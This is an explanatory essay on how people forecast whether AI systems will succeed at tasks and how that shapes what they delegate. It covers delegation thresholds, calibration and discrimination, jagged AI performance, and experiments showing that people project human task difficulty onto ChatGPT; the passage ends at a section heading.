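# How ordinary people forecast whether AI will succeed, and how their forecasts shape what they delegate to it

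## Forecasting an AI's success and deciding whether to use it

People who use an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini often decide whether to give it a task or do the task themselves. The decision depends on whether they think the AI will get the task right, which they usually have to guess before seeing an answer. A guess expressed as a number ("80% likely to get this right") is a forecast of success. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how people make these forecasts, how accurate the forecasts are, and what people do with them.

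*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) starts with a student who lets an AI fix the grammar in an essay, then trusts the same system to plan a trip to a city the student has never seen. The student can see that the corrected sentences are better, but has much less evidence for judging the itinerary. Following the itinerary unchanged is delegation, meaning that the AI does the task in place of a person. If the student only collects ideas from the AI and makes the plan alone, Biswas and colleagues call it consultation, and a bad suggestion then does less harm.

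Many of these choices involve very small tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares what participants said they would do with what they did. Almost none said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. Some everyday use therefore probably involves no considered forecast, and an experiment that asks people for one may add a step they would otherwise skip.

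### Three judgements about the same AI

Studies of how well people understand an AI measure three different things, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another.

A forecast is a prediction, made before the AI answers, of whether it will succeed at a particular task. In an early experiment, *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), people looked at a photograph and a question about it, such as how many people are in the picture, and predicted whether an AI called Vicki would answer correctly. They did not see Vicki's answer. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) similarly asked participants to predict ChatGPT's performance on school mathematics problems, and gave them a financial incentive to predict well.

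Judging an answer you can see takes different knowledge from forecasting whether an AI will answer correctly. Someone who knows the capital of Australia can mark an AI's answer to that question without knowing anything about AI. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with language models instead of people. One model predicted whether another had answered exam questions correctly, sometimes seeing the answer and sometimes not (the "answerless" setting). When the answers were visible, the stronger model predicted better, which the paper attributes to its greater knowledge of the correct answers. Skill at marking answers is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting.

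Biswas and colleagues asked 240 participants to estimate an AI's overall accuracy at whole classes of tasks, namely grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. These estimates were a better predictor of whether participants relied on the AI than their confidence in themselves was. Overall accuracy is also the easiest of the three to learn, since a published test score or a few weeks of use will give a rough figure. But someone can know that an AI is right 80% of the time and still not know which tasks it gets wrong.

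### When delegating pays

Delegation pays when the expected value of the AI's attempt, less the costs of checking and of errors, exceeds the value of doing the task oneself. Let *p* be the chance that the AI succeeds, *V* the value of a correct result, *L* the harm from a wrong one, *k* the cost of prompting and checking, and *W* what the person would net by doing the work. The rule is

$$pV-(1-p)L-k>W, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{W+L+k}{V+L}.$$

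Delegating is worthwhile only if the forecast exceeds the fraction on the right. Suppose a summary of a long document is worth 10 to someone who could reliably write it with effort worth 4, so *W* is 6, and that prompting and skimming take effort worth 1. If a wrong summary is useless but harmless, *L* is 0 and the threshold is 7/10, or 70%. If a wrong summary would reach a client and do damage worth 20, the threshold rises to 27/30, or 90%, even though the AI is the same.

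Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, work out a fuller version in which the worker also chooses how hard to check. A worker who catches a share φ of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks succeeds with probability

$$p_a+(1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w,$$

where $p_a$ and $p_w$ are the AI's and the worker's own chances of success. Their illustrative values are 65% for the AI and 75% for the worker. At those values, a worker who catches four errors in five ends up right 86% of the time, better than either alone. (The formula supposes that checking never leads anyone to throw out a correct answer, which is generous.) Forecasting and marking enter this expression in different places: the forecast is an estimate of $p_a$, while skill at marking is φ. A person with a poor forecast and a sharp eye can still do well, at the price of a lot of checking.

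It can also make sense to delegate to an AI that is less accurate than oneself. In the same illustration, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so delegating without checking is worth 3.1 on average. Doing the task by hand is worth 4.5 minus the effort. Anyone who values the effort saved at more than 1.4 is therefore better off delegating, even though the AI is ten percentage points less accurate. Computer scientists who design systems that route cases between people and machines often use a simpler rule, which gives the case to the person whenever the person is more likely to be right. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out this rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. It is the right rule when only accuracy matters, but it ignores the effort saved, which is most of the reason someone with a pile of work and a deadline would use AI.

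In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is almost always zero or one, and a small change in the AI's accuracy or the worker's checking can flip it. By the same arithmetic, the most harmful forecasting errors are large ones that lead to the wrong decision. Suppose delegating is better only when the AI's chance of success is above 70%. Someone who forecasts 95% when the true chance is 75% still decides correctly. Someone who forecasts 71% when the true chance is 69% decides wrongly but loses little, because the two options have nearly the same payoff that close to the threshold.

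In early 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, described the decision to use AI in terms of time in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*. The user prompts the AI, checks the result and does the job by hand if the result is bad. With one attempt, this saves time on average if the chance of success is greater than the time spent prompting and checking divided by the time needed to do the job by hand. If a task takes an hour by hand and thirty minutes to check, the break-even chance of success is 50% before counting any prompting time. Fifteen minutes of prompting raises it to 75%.

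AI can fail far more often on long tasks than on short ones and still save time. Mollick's example comes from GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and each result took about an hour to check. GPT-5.2 tied or beat the professionals 72% of the time, and Mollick estimates that using it would save three hours per task on average. That implies about two hours of prompting and checking per task. Since two hours is 29% of seven, trying the AI saves time on average if it succeeds more than 29% of the time. The weakness of this calculation is its assumption that checking catches every bad result, so that a failure only wastes time.

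### Calibration and discrimination

People's forecasts can be good in two separate ways. The first is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the tasks a person gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. The second is discrimination, which means that the person gives higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

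Studies often use three measures of forecast quality. To calculate calibration error, researchers group forecasts of similar probability, find the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of tasks that succeeded, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is zero. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AUC does not measure calibration.

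Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 tasks, and a user forecasts an 80% chance of success for every one. The user is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecasts don't separate the tasks the AI will get right from those it will get wrong. If the user delegates every task with a forecast of at least 70%, the AI gets all 100, including the 20 it will get wrong. Raising the threshold to 90% means the user delegates nothing, even though the AI would get 80 tasks right.

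A sorter, by comparison, gives 80 of the tasks a 95% chance of success, and 76 of them succeed. The sorter gives the other 20 a 20% chance, and 4 succeed. A timid sorter divides the tasks the same way but says 60% and 10%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC | Delegated at a 70% bar | Delegated at a 90% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 100 (80 right) | 0 |
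| Sorter | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 | 80 (76 right) | 80 (76 right) |
| Timid sorter | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

With the values from the document summary, the flat forecaster gains 100 units over doing everything by hand when the bar is 70%, and the sorter gains 200. At the 90% bar, the flat forecaster gains nothing and the sorter gains 120. The timid sorter tells the tasks apart well but gains nothing at either bar, and has a slightly worse Brier score than the flat forecaster, who says 80% every time. The timid sorter's problem is easier to fix, because anyone who learns to read their 60% as 95% recovers the whole benefit. Relabelling can't help the flat forecaster, because giving every task the same number doesn't show which tasks to hold back. Some researchers try to supply that information with an assessor, a separate model that predicts whether a given AI will succeed on a given task.

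Real forecasters can also have one of these qualities without the other. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had language models forecast their own success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Comparing the average forecast with average success is a coarse check, though, because a forecaster who overestimates success on hard tasks and underestimates it on easy ones by the same amount would pass.

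Nalisnick and colleagues explain why such a coarse check is easy to pass. Calibration is always relative to some grouping of the cases. If all the cases are in one group, a forecaster only needs to know the average, which is all the flat forecaster knows. If the tasks are split by subject, then by length, then by wording, calibration within every group requires more and more knowledge of where the AI succeeds. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system that routes cases between a person and a model has to be calibrated finely enough to identify where each is better. This is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot has roughly the opposite problem, because they have a fair idea of their own strengths but know much less about the chatbot's.

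### Jaggedness

Most people could predict fairly well which tasks a human colleague can do by judging how difficult each task is. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can presumably count the mugs on a table. This method is less reliable for AI systems because of their jaggedness, which means that they can fail on tasks people find easy and succeed on tasks people find hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

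On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published a test made of questions that are easy for people in *Humanity's First Exam*. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from more than one company failed on both.

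Claude Fable 5.2, the best of Anthropic's models on this test, was right 93.4% of the time on a single try. Its chance of answering correctly on all sixteen tries, four on each of four closely related versions of a question, averaged 73.7%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so we can't tell from these figures how often an ordinary user would meet such failures. They also found that, averaged across models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. Even someone who knew everything about the model could therefore give only a probability of success on those questions.

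*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers an explanation of why people misjudge where AI will succeed. Humans draw on shared abilities across different tasks, such as common sense and keeping track of their own thinking, and AI models lack some of these abilities. Intuitions about how success on one task carries over to the next therefore work for judging people but go badly wrong for AI. This causal argument rests partly on a presumption that the missing abilities make AI's performance uneven.

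The user's loss from jaggedness is easier to calculate. In Gans's model, the payoff from using the AI on task *x* is $1-\sigma^2(x)/q$, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the AI's expected squared error on that task and *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when the stakes are high. A "blind" user cannot see $\sigma^2(x)$ and has to decide based on the average error. That average is $1/(3\lambda)$, where λ is the density of points at which the AI has the right answer, so the blind user adopts the AI only if *q* is at least that large. A user who can see the error on each task uses the AI only where the error is below *q*, and benefits however small *q* is. Gans calls this user "calibrated", but the two users differ in discrimination, in the sense above. The blind user is the flat forecaster, and the "calibrated" user is a perfect version of the sorter.

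Gans also argues that the average itself can mislead, because users spend more of their time in the large gaps in an AI's knowledge than a count of the gaps would suggest. The analogy is a bridge with equal numbers of two-metre and eight-metre spans, where the long spans sag. The average span is five metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones, so the average the walker experiences is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span, but the walker would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. On this account, a better AI fails less often, but it is no easier to predict where it will fail. This assumes that progress fills in an AI's knowledge evenly, and a developer who targets known weak spots could do better.

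Users seldom see the AI's error on each task, so they have to sort tasks by something else. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, they mostly sorted by how hard each task would be for a person.

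## Judging AI by what is hard for people

People assume that the features of a task that predict human success also predict AI success, a habit Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. They focus most on human difficulty, the share of people who get a task wrong. A maths question that 30 people in 100 get wrong has a difficulty of 30. Someone who projects will trust ChatGPT more with long division than with calculus, because they would trust a person more with long division.

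In the June 2024 draft of their paper, they called the idea "performance anthropomorphism" and applied it only to task difficulty. In a February 2025 version, they renamed it and extended it to other features, such as whether a wrong answer looks like a misunderstanding a person might have, which they tested with a parenting chatbot. People can project onto an AI without thinking it is a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites much older research by Reeves, Nass and Moon, who found that people apply social habits to computers they know are not human.

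### The ability model

A teacher who sees a pupil fail to add two small numbers will expect less of that pupil in algebra, because the teacher thinks both results depend on the pupil's ability at maths. The ability model is the assumption that one hidden level of ability, together with task difficulty, determines success on every task in a domain. Dreyfuss and Raux write the chance of success as $p(\theta,\delta)$, where θ is the ability of the person or AI attempting the task and δ is the task's difficulty. The forecaster knows δ and has to infer θ from results.

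In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success on any task, and more difficulty never raises it for any agent. So if Ana is better than Ben at fractions, Ben can't be better than Ana at geometry. People often break this rule, but it is a decent approximation for school maths, and examiners rely on something like it whenever they give a pupil a single score.

The model also needs an assumption about how much each result reveals. Take a stronger agent with ability θ′ and a weaker one with ability θ, and a harder task δ′ and an easier one δ. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that

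$$\frac{p(\theta',\delta')}{p(\theta,\delta')}\ge\frac{p(\theta',\delta)}{p(\theta,\delta)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-p(\theta',\delta')}{1-p(\theta,\delta')}\ge\frac{1-p(\theta',\delta)}{1-p(\theta,\delta)}.$$

The left inequality is about successes. Almost everyone succeeds at easy tasks, so an easy success is weak evidence of ability. A hard success is good evidence, because the stronger agent may succeed several times as often as the weaker one on hard tasks. The right inequality is about failures. The ratio there is below one because the stronger agent fails less often. It is far below one on easy tasks, where most failures come from weak agents, so an easy failure is strong evidence of low ability. Nearly everyone fails at hard tasks, so the ratio is close to one and a hard failure is only weak evidence of low ability.

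The direction of the failure inequality is easy to get wrong, but the logistic curve gives a quick check. This is the S-shaped curve that test designers often use, with $p=1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)})$. The ratio of the two agents' failure rates is then

$$\frac{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta'-\delta}},$$

which rises from $e^{\theta-\theta'}$ on very easy tasks to 1 on very hard ones. It increases with difficulty, as the inequality requires. The ratio of success rates increases too, from 1 to $e^{\theta'-\theta}$.

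Multiple-choice tests complicate this a little. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), the school test from which Dreyfuss and Raux took their questions, scores pupils with

$$p=c+(1-c)\,\frac{e^{a(\theta-\delta)}}{1+e^{a(\theta-\delta)}},$$

where *a* controls how sharply a question separates strong pupils from weak ones and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer. Dreyfuss and Raux offer this formula as an example that meets all their conditions, but once guessing is possible it doesn't quite. On a question far beyond everybody, a correct answer is mostly luck and hardly distinguishes the strong from the weak. With four options, *a* set to 1 and two agents two units of ability apart, the ratio of success rates is 1.08 on a very easy question. It rises to about 1.8 on a question that the stronger agent has an even chance of knowing, then falls to 1.05 on one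 that is out of reach for both. The failure condition survives guessing. In the appendix to the later version, Dreyfuss and Raux restrict their assumption to the easier part of the difficulty range, which leaves out the most extreme questions.

### What one result reveals

Suppose a forecaster thinks an agent is equally likely to have high or low ability. A high-ability agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a low-ability agent succeeds on 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Before seeing any results, the forecaster gives the agent a 40% chance of succeeding on a hard task, halfway between 60% and 20%.

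The forecaster then watches the agent fail an easy task. High-ability agents do this 5% of the time and low-ability agents 30% of the time, so the odds of high ability drop from even to 1 to 6, or a probability of 1/7. The new forecast for a hard task is

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\times 60\%+\tfrac{6}{7}\times 20\%\approx 26\%.$$

The same calculation gives the other three cases.

| Result seen | Odds of high ability | New forecast for a hard task | Change in points |
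|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failure | 1 to 6 | 26% | −14 |
| Hard failure | 1 to 2 | 33% | −7 |
| Easy success | 19 to 14 | 43% | +3 |
| Hard success | 3 to 1 | 50% | +10 |

Failing an easy task lowers a forecaster's confidence in the agent about twice as much as failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task raises it more than three times as much as succeeding at an easy one. These updates are correct given the forecaster's assumptions, which may be roughly right for a human agent.

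Now suppose human difficulty has no bearing on whether the agent succeeds. A good system gets 90% of tasks right and a poor one gets 70%, whether the tasks are easy or hard for people. A forecaster who knows this, and again starts with even odds that the system is good or poor, predicts an 80% chance of success. That drops to 75% after a failure and rises to 81% after a success, whether the task was adding single digits or solving an integral. So if people react differently to an AI's results on easy and hard tasks, they are treating human difficulty as relevant to its success.

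### How hard a task looks for an AI

People know a fair amount about what other people find hard, and much less about what is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they fill the gap by mixing the two:

$$\text{perceived AI difficulty}=\lambda\times\text{human difficulty}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{true AI difficulty}.$$

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a forecaster projects human difficulty onto an AI. If a question has a difficulty of 80 for people and 10 for an AI, a forecaster with λ = 1 judges its difficulty for the AI to be 80. A forecaster with λ = 0.5 judges it to be 45, and one with λ = 0 correctly judges it to be 10.

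One way to arrive at this formula makes projection look quite sensible. A forecaster starts by supposing that a task is about as hard for an AI as for a person, give or take some spread $\sigma_H$. They then get a rough impression of the true AI difficulty, perhaps from using the system or reading about it, with an error of typical size $\sigma_s$. The best way to combine the two puts a weight on human difficulty of

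$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_H^2}.$$

If a person's impression is twice as uncertain as their starting assumption, λ, the weight on human difficulty, is 4/5. Newcomers have poor impressions, so they should rely heavily on human difficulty, and λ should fall with experience. People who already suspect that AI is jagged are less certain of the starting assumption (they have a larger $\sigma_H$), so they should project less from the start.

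The formula assumes that any weight forecasters don't put on human difficulty goes on the truth. This assumption is generous to them because it rules out other errors, such as thinking that long questions are hard for an AI when they aren't.

### The forecasting experiment

To test whether people project human difficulty onto AI, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people was known. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS tests for fourth-graders, eighth-graders and students in their last year of high school. They left out questions that depended on a picture, because ChatGPT could not read images at the time. They got many of the questions by writing to the body that runs the tests. These questions were not online, so ChatGPT could not have seen them in training.

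The difficulty scores come from 18,360 answers by 1,342 adults on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. The average question had a difficulty of 30.3. About 95% of answers to the easiest tenth of the questions were correct, compared with 21% for the hardest tenth. People did no better than guessing on the hardest questions because the wrong options on these tests are designed to be tempting.

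In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) each question once. It answered 82% correctly, and its success had no detectable relation to how hard people found the questions. It failed about a fifth of the questions that nearly everyone gets right and about a fifth of those that nearly everyone gets wrong, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

This result applies to one 2023 model. The researchers also tested Google's Bard in the same month, and its accuracy did fall as questions got harder for people, from about 74% on the easiest questions to about half on those that 80% of people miss. Even so, difficulty explained only 2% of the variation in Bard's results. GPT-4 answered roughly 95% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy declined slightly with difficulty. A user who expected AI to struggle with the same questions as people would therefore have judged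 Bard somewhat more accurately than ChatGPT, although Bard was the weaker system.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected the forecasts in December 2023. They randomly assigned new Prolific participants to predict the answers of either a randomly chosen person or ChatGPT. After they excluded participants who failed attention and comprehension checks, 222 people had predicted a person's answers and 911 had predicted ChatGPT's. Fewer than a quarter of the ChatGPT group had ever used such a system, so the group first watched short clips of it writing a cover letter, explaining wormholes and attempting a logic puzzle. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew the other existed.

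Participants answered each of ten questions themselves, then gave the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered it correctly. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer and could earn another 10 cents for each forecast, under a rule that gave them the best chance of winning the money if they forecast honestly. They also received a flat $2 for about fifteen minutes of work, so the possible bonus of $1.80 was nearly as large as the basic pay.

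One further forecast per person, from the second part of the experiment, brings the total to eleven each.

| | Predicting a person | Predicting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 222 | 911 |
| Forecasts | 2,442 | 10,021 |
| Average forecast | 64% | 80% |
| Forecasts of exactly 100% | 14% | 43% |
| Forecast on the easiest questions | about 85% | about 90% |
| Forecast on the hardest questions | about 30% | about 65% |
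| Change in forecast per point of difficulty | −0.66 | −0.32 |
| Variation in forecasts explained by difficulty | 39% | 12% |

Both groups gave lower forecasts for harder questions. When a question was ten points harder for people, forecasts fell by 6.6 percentage points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants thought ChatGPT would beat a person at every level of difficulty, and 43% of their forecasts for it were 100%. Only about 3% of them forecast 100% for every question, so most of those who were certain about some questions had doubts about others.

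### An accurate average and poor sorting

On average, participants forecast that ChatGPT would be 80% accurate, and its true accuracy was 82%. But they overestimated it on the easiest questions, at 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, at 65%, so the two errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

Dreyfuss and Raux compared each person's forecasts with the results. When someone gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of answering one question correctly and a 0% chance on another, it was on average only 6 percentage points more likely to get the first one right. For forecasts of human answers, the gap was 58 points.

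These figures also show whether participants were more accurate for giving different forecasts for different questions. Suppose someone moves a forecast by *x* from their own average, and the true chance of success moves by *bx*. On average the squared error changes by $x^2(1-2b)$, so varying the forecast improves the Brier score only if *b* is above 0.5. In forecasts about people, *b* was 0.58, so varying them improved the score slightly. In forecasts about ChatGPT, *b* was 0.06, so participants would have scored better by repeating their own average for every question.

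Dreyfuss and Raux also report that forecasts explained 39% of the variation in human performance and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they measured the two differently. They compared human forecasts with the share of people who got each question right, an average over dozens of answers, but had only one ChatGPT answer per question, which depends much more on luck. If they had scored the human forecasts against single answers, the 39% would probably have shrunk to around 10%. That is still far above 0.2%, so the conclusion stands.

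### Changing a forecast after one result

The ability model also implies that people should react most strongly to failures on easy questions and successes on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in the second part of the experiment, with 231 people predicting a person's performance and 830 predicting ChatGPT's. Each participant forecast whether the person or ChatGPT would correctly answer one of ten very hard questions. They then saw whether the same person, or ChatGPT, had correctly answered a different question, either easy or hard, and revised their forecast. The ChatGPT group also saw a screenshot of its answer, partly because some of its mistakes on easy questions were hard to believe.

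The results mostly fit the model. After a success by ChatGPT, forecasts rose by an extra 1.6 percentage points for every ten points of difficulty in the question it had solved. The average easy success was on a question of difficulty 7 and the average hard success on one of difficulty 87, so a hard success raised forecasts by about 13 points more than an easy one. After a failure, forecasts fell by 0.7 points less for every ten points of difficulty, a difference of about 5 points between the average easy failure and the average hard one. The effects for human agents were in the same direction but larger, at 2.1 points per ten points of difficulty for successes and 1.6 for failures.

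In the two-type example above, a question's difficulty matters about equally after successes and failures, but in the experiment it mattered much more after successes. This is partly because the "hard" questions that ChatGPT failed were easier than the researchers had planned. Adjusting for each question's actual difficulty reduces the asymmetry but doesn't remove it.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may also have reasoned directly from one task to a similar one. The question they had to predict was always hard, so solving another hard question raises the forecast both because it is good evidence of ability and because the two questions are similar. Failing an easy question should lower the forecast more if participants reason from ability, but failing a hard question should lower it more if they reason from similarity.

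The failures are the more important test, because a participant with no notion of general ability would also react more to hard successes than to easy ones, simply by thinking "it solved a hard one, so it can probably solve this hard one". Only a belief in general ability explains why an easy failure should lower the forecast for a hard question more than a hard failure does. The evidence for this is solid for human agents, where the estimate is more than three times its standard error. For ChatGPT the estimate is only twice its standard error, which just reaches the usual 5% level of significance. The experiment therefore shows clearly that people use human difficulty when they forecast an AI's success, and less clearly that they draw the same conclusions from an AI's failures as from a person's. The test would have been cleaner if participants had predicted an easy question after seeing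 a hard success, because similarity and general ability would then have predicted opposite results for successes too. The researchers chose hard questions to leave room for forecasts to rise.

### Why difficulty matters less for ChatGPT

As tasks got harder, forecasts for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as forecasts for people. This could mean that people project only in part, with λ around a half, or that they project completely but also think machines are very good at maths. In the two-type example, a forecaster who is sure of low ability predicts 70% success on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, a gap of 50 points. One who is sure of high ability predicts 95% and 60%, a gap of 35. Both forecasters take full account of human difficulty, and the second gap is smaller only because a very able agent has little trouble with either kind of task.

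Dreyfuss and Raux didn't ask participants how able they thought ChatGPT was, so they cannot separate these explanations directly. A third possible explanation is that people think difficulty affects machines' chances of success differently. Instead, they looked for people who were as optimistic about humans as the average participant was about ChatGPT. They took the 10% of the human group with the highest average forecasts, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each had seen. These optimists' forecasts for a person were almost the same as the average participant's forecasts for ChatGPT at every level of difficulty. This suggests that the flatter slope comes at least partly from a high opinion of ChatGPT's ability.

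The comparison is suggestive, but it uses only 245 forecasts from about 22 people. Selecting people by their average forecast also biases it. Forecasts can't go above 100%, so those from people with a high average have less room to vary, whatever the reason for their optimism.

A second comparison in the paper has a worse version of this problem. Dreyfuss and Raux grouped participants by their average forecast on the hardest fifth of the questions and found similar slopes for people and for ChatGPT within each group. This grouping fixes the hard end of the line in advance. The easy end is close to the maximum for most participants, because nearly everyone expects success on very easy questions. Two lines that share both ends will have similar slopes even if the reasoning behind them is different.

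With λ at a half, the formula puts the other half of the weight on the true AI difficulty, so participants' forecasts should have contained information about which questions ChatGPT would miss. The accuracy figures show that they contained almost none. If these participants did give human difficulty less weight, the rest of their forecasts seems to have come from noise or a general faith in computers, not from knowledge of ChatGPT. Exactly 100% was the forecast in 43% of cases, which suggests that faith in computers had a large influence. Many people may have thought of ChatGPT as a kind of calculator until the questions began to look hard.

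A better test would use a subject in which people expect AI to do worse than humans, such as judging whether a joke will offend someone. If people project fully and have a low opinion of the AI, the slope of their forecasts for it should be about as steep as for humans, provided the tasks are not so hard that forecasts cannot fall any further. If λ is around a half, the slope for AI should still be flatter than the slope for humans.

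### Whose difficulty people project

The experiment leaves some doubt about whether participants judged how hard a question was for people in general or for themselves. They had just tried to solve each question, so someone who struggled with one about fractions may have lowered the forecast because they found it hard. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* describes a related effect, self-projection, in which people expect an AI to choose what they would choose. Dreyfuss and Raux relate forecasts to each question's difficulty for the average person. This correlates with its difficulty for the individual, so their slopes could reflect either. The distinction matters because experts who project their own difficulty will expect an AI to easily do specialist work that most people could not begin, while novices will expect it to struggle with the same work.

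The way a system is described also seems to affect people's forecasts. In their later experiment on adoption, Dreyfuss and Raux described the same ChatGPT answers either in human-like terms or as the output of a "black box". Participants' forecasts for easy and hard tasks were more closely linked when the description was human-like.

### When projection is reasonable

In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux said that projection makes people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". Whether a reaction is too strong depends on the AI. How hard people found a school maths problem did not help predict whether the ChatGPT of August 2023 would solve it, so any extra reaction to an easy mistake was unwarranted. For Bard, a slightly stronger reaction to easy mistakes would have been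 justified. Dreyfuss and Raux are more cautious in their paper, where they decline to call projection a bias because a typical user knows very little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, and needs some starting point.

The ability model has the advantage of speed. Someone who uses an AI for twenty kinds of task and refuses to generalise between them needs several results for each kind, perhaps a hundred in all, to learn where it fails. Many users will give up or settle into habits long before that. A user with the ability model can form an opinion after five results. The opinion may be wrong, but it will be roughly right if success does depend on a general ability. The case for projecting from human difficulty therefore depends on how closely AI performance follows it, which varies by subject and by model.

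The theory applies to judgments of people as well as machines. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a person who makes basic grammatical mistakes in a foreign language. In a native speaker, such mistakes might be a sign of poor education. A listener who judges a non-native speaker the same way may underestimate the speaker's other abilities.

People can correct an error like this by paying attention to results, provided they revise the underlying assumption and not only their estimate of ability. A separate experiment suggests that this is hard. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) used the same family of test-scoring models to work out what people believed about themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants tended to overestimate the AI relative to themselves. They also expected its abilities to be highly correlated, so that an agent good at one thing would be good at the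 others, and they kept expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

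## Generalising from one AI answer to the next

Someone who has watched an AI solve a university physics problem will probably trust it with simple arithmetic, but will have learned little about its knowledge of Japanese literature. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind such judgements the human generalization function. Given one question, the AI's answer to it and a second question, the function returns a person's belief that the AI will answer the second correctly. The ability model is one candidate for this rule. Vafa and colleagues tried to learn the rule from thousands of people's judgements, without assuming the ability model or any other.

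Let $b(x\mid f)$ be a person's forecast that an AI *f* will answer question *x* correctly, and let $b(x\mid x',f)$ be that forecast after the person sees the AI's answer to another question, *x′*. If the person thinks the two questions are unrelated, the two forecasts are equal.

### Fixed questions and chosen questions

Developers usually test an AI on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Its score is

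$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f(x)),$$

where *p(x)* is question *x*'s share of the test, and *t* is 1 if the AI answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Users don't work through a fixed set. They tend to ask the questions they expect the AI to get right, so its accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x)),$$

where $h(x\mid f)$ is question *x*'s share of what people give to this particular AI. A developer can raise the second score by making the AI right more often, or by making it easier for people to tell where it will be right.

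Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The weaker model's user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, while the stronger model's user wrongly concludes that it can do all maths.

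| | Right on all 30 questions | Questions the user asks | Right on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 of 30 | Arithmetic only | 10 of 10 |
| Stronger model | 20 of 30 | All three topics | 20 of 30 |

The stronger model correctly answers every question the weaker one does, plus ten more. But when people use them, the stronger model's accuracy is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker one.

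Vafa and colleagues prove that any weaker model can outperform a stronger one, provided the stronger one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. This happens if users give the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. The proof doesn't show how often real users choose so badly.

A reversal in accuracy also doesn't have to hurt the user. The stronger model's user gets ten extra right answers along with ten wrong ones. If a right answer gains the user *V*, a wrong one loses *L* and effort is negligible, that user nets $20V-10L$, against $10V$ for the weaker model's user. The stronger model is worse only if *L* is larger than *V*, or equivalently, if the user should not delegate at a forecast below 50%. Accuracy on the questions asked doesn't show this, because it leaves out the questions the weaker model's user had to answer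 some other way.

### What people infer from one answer

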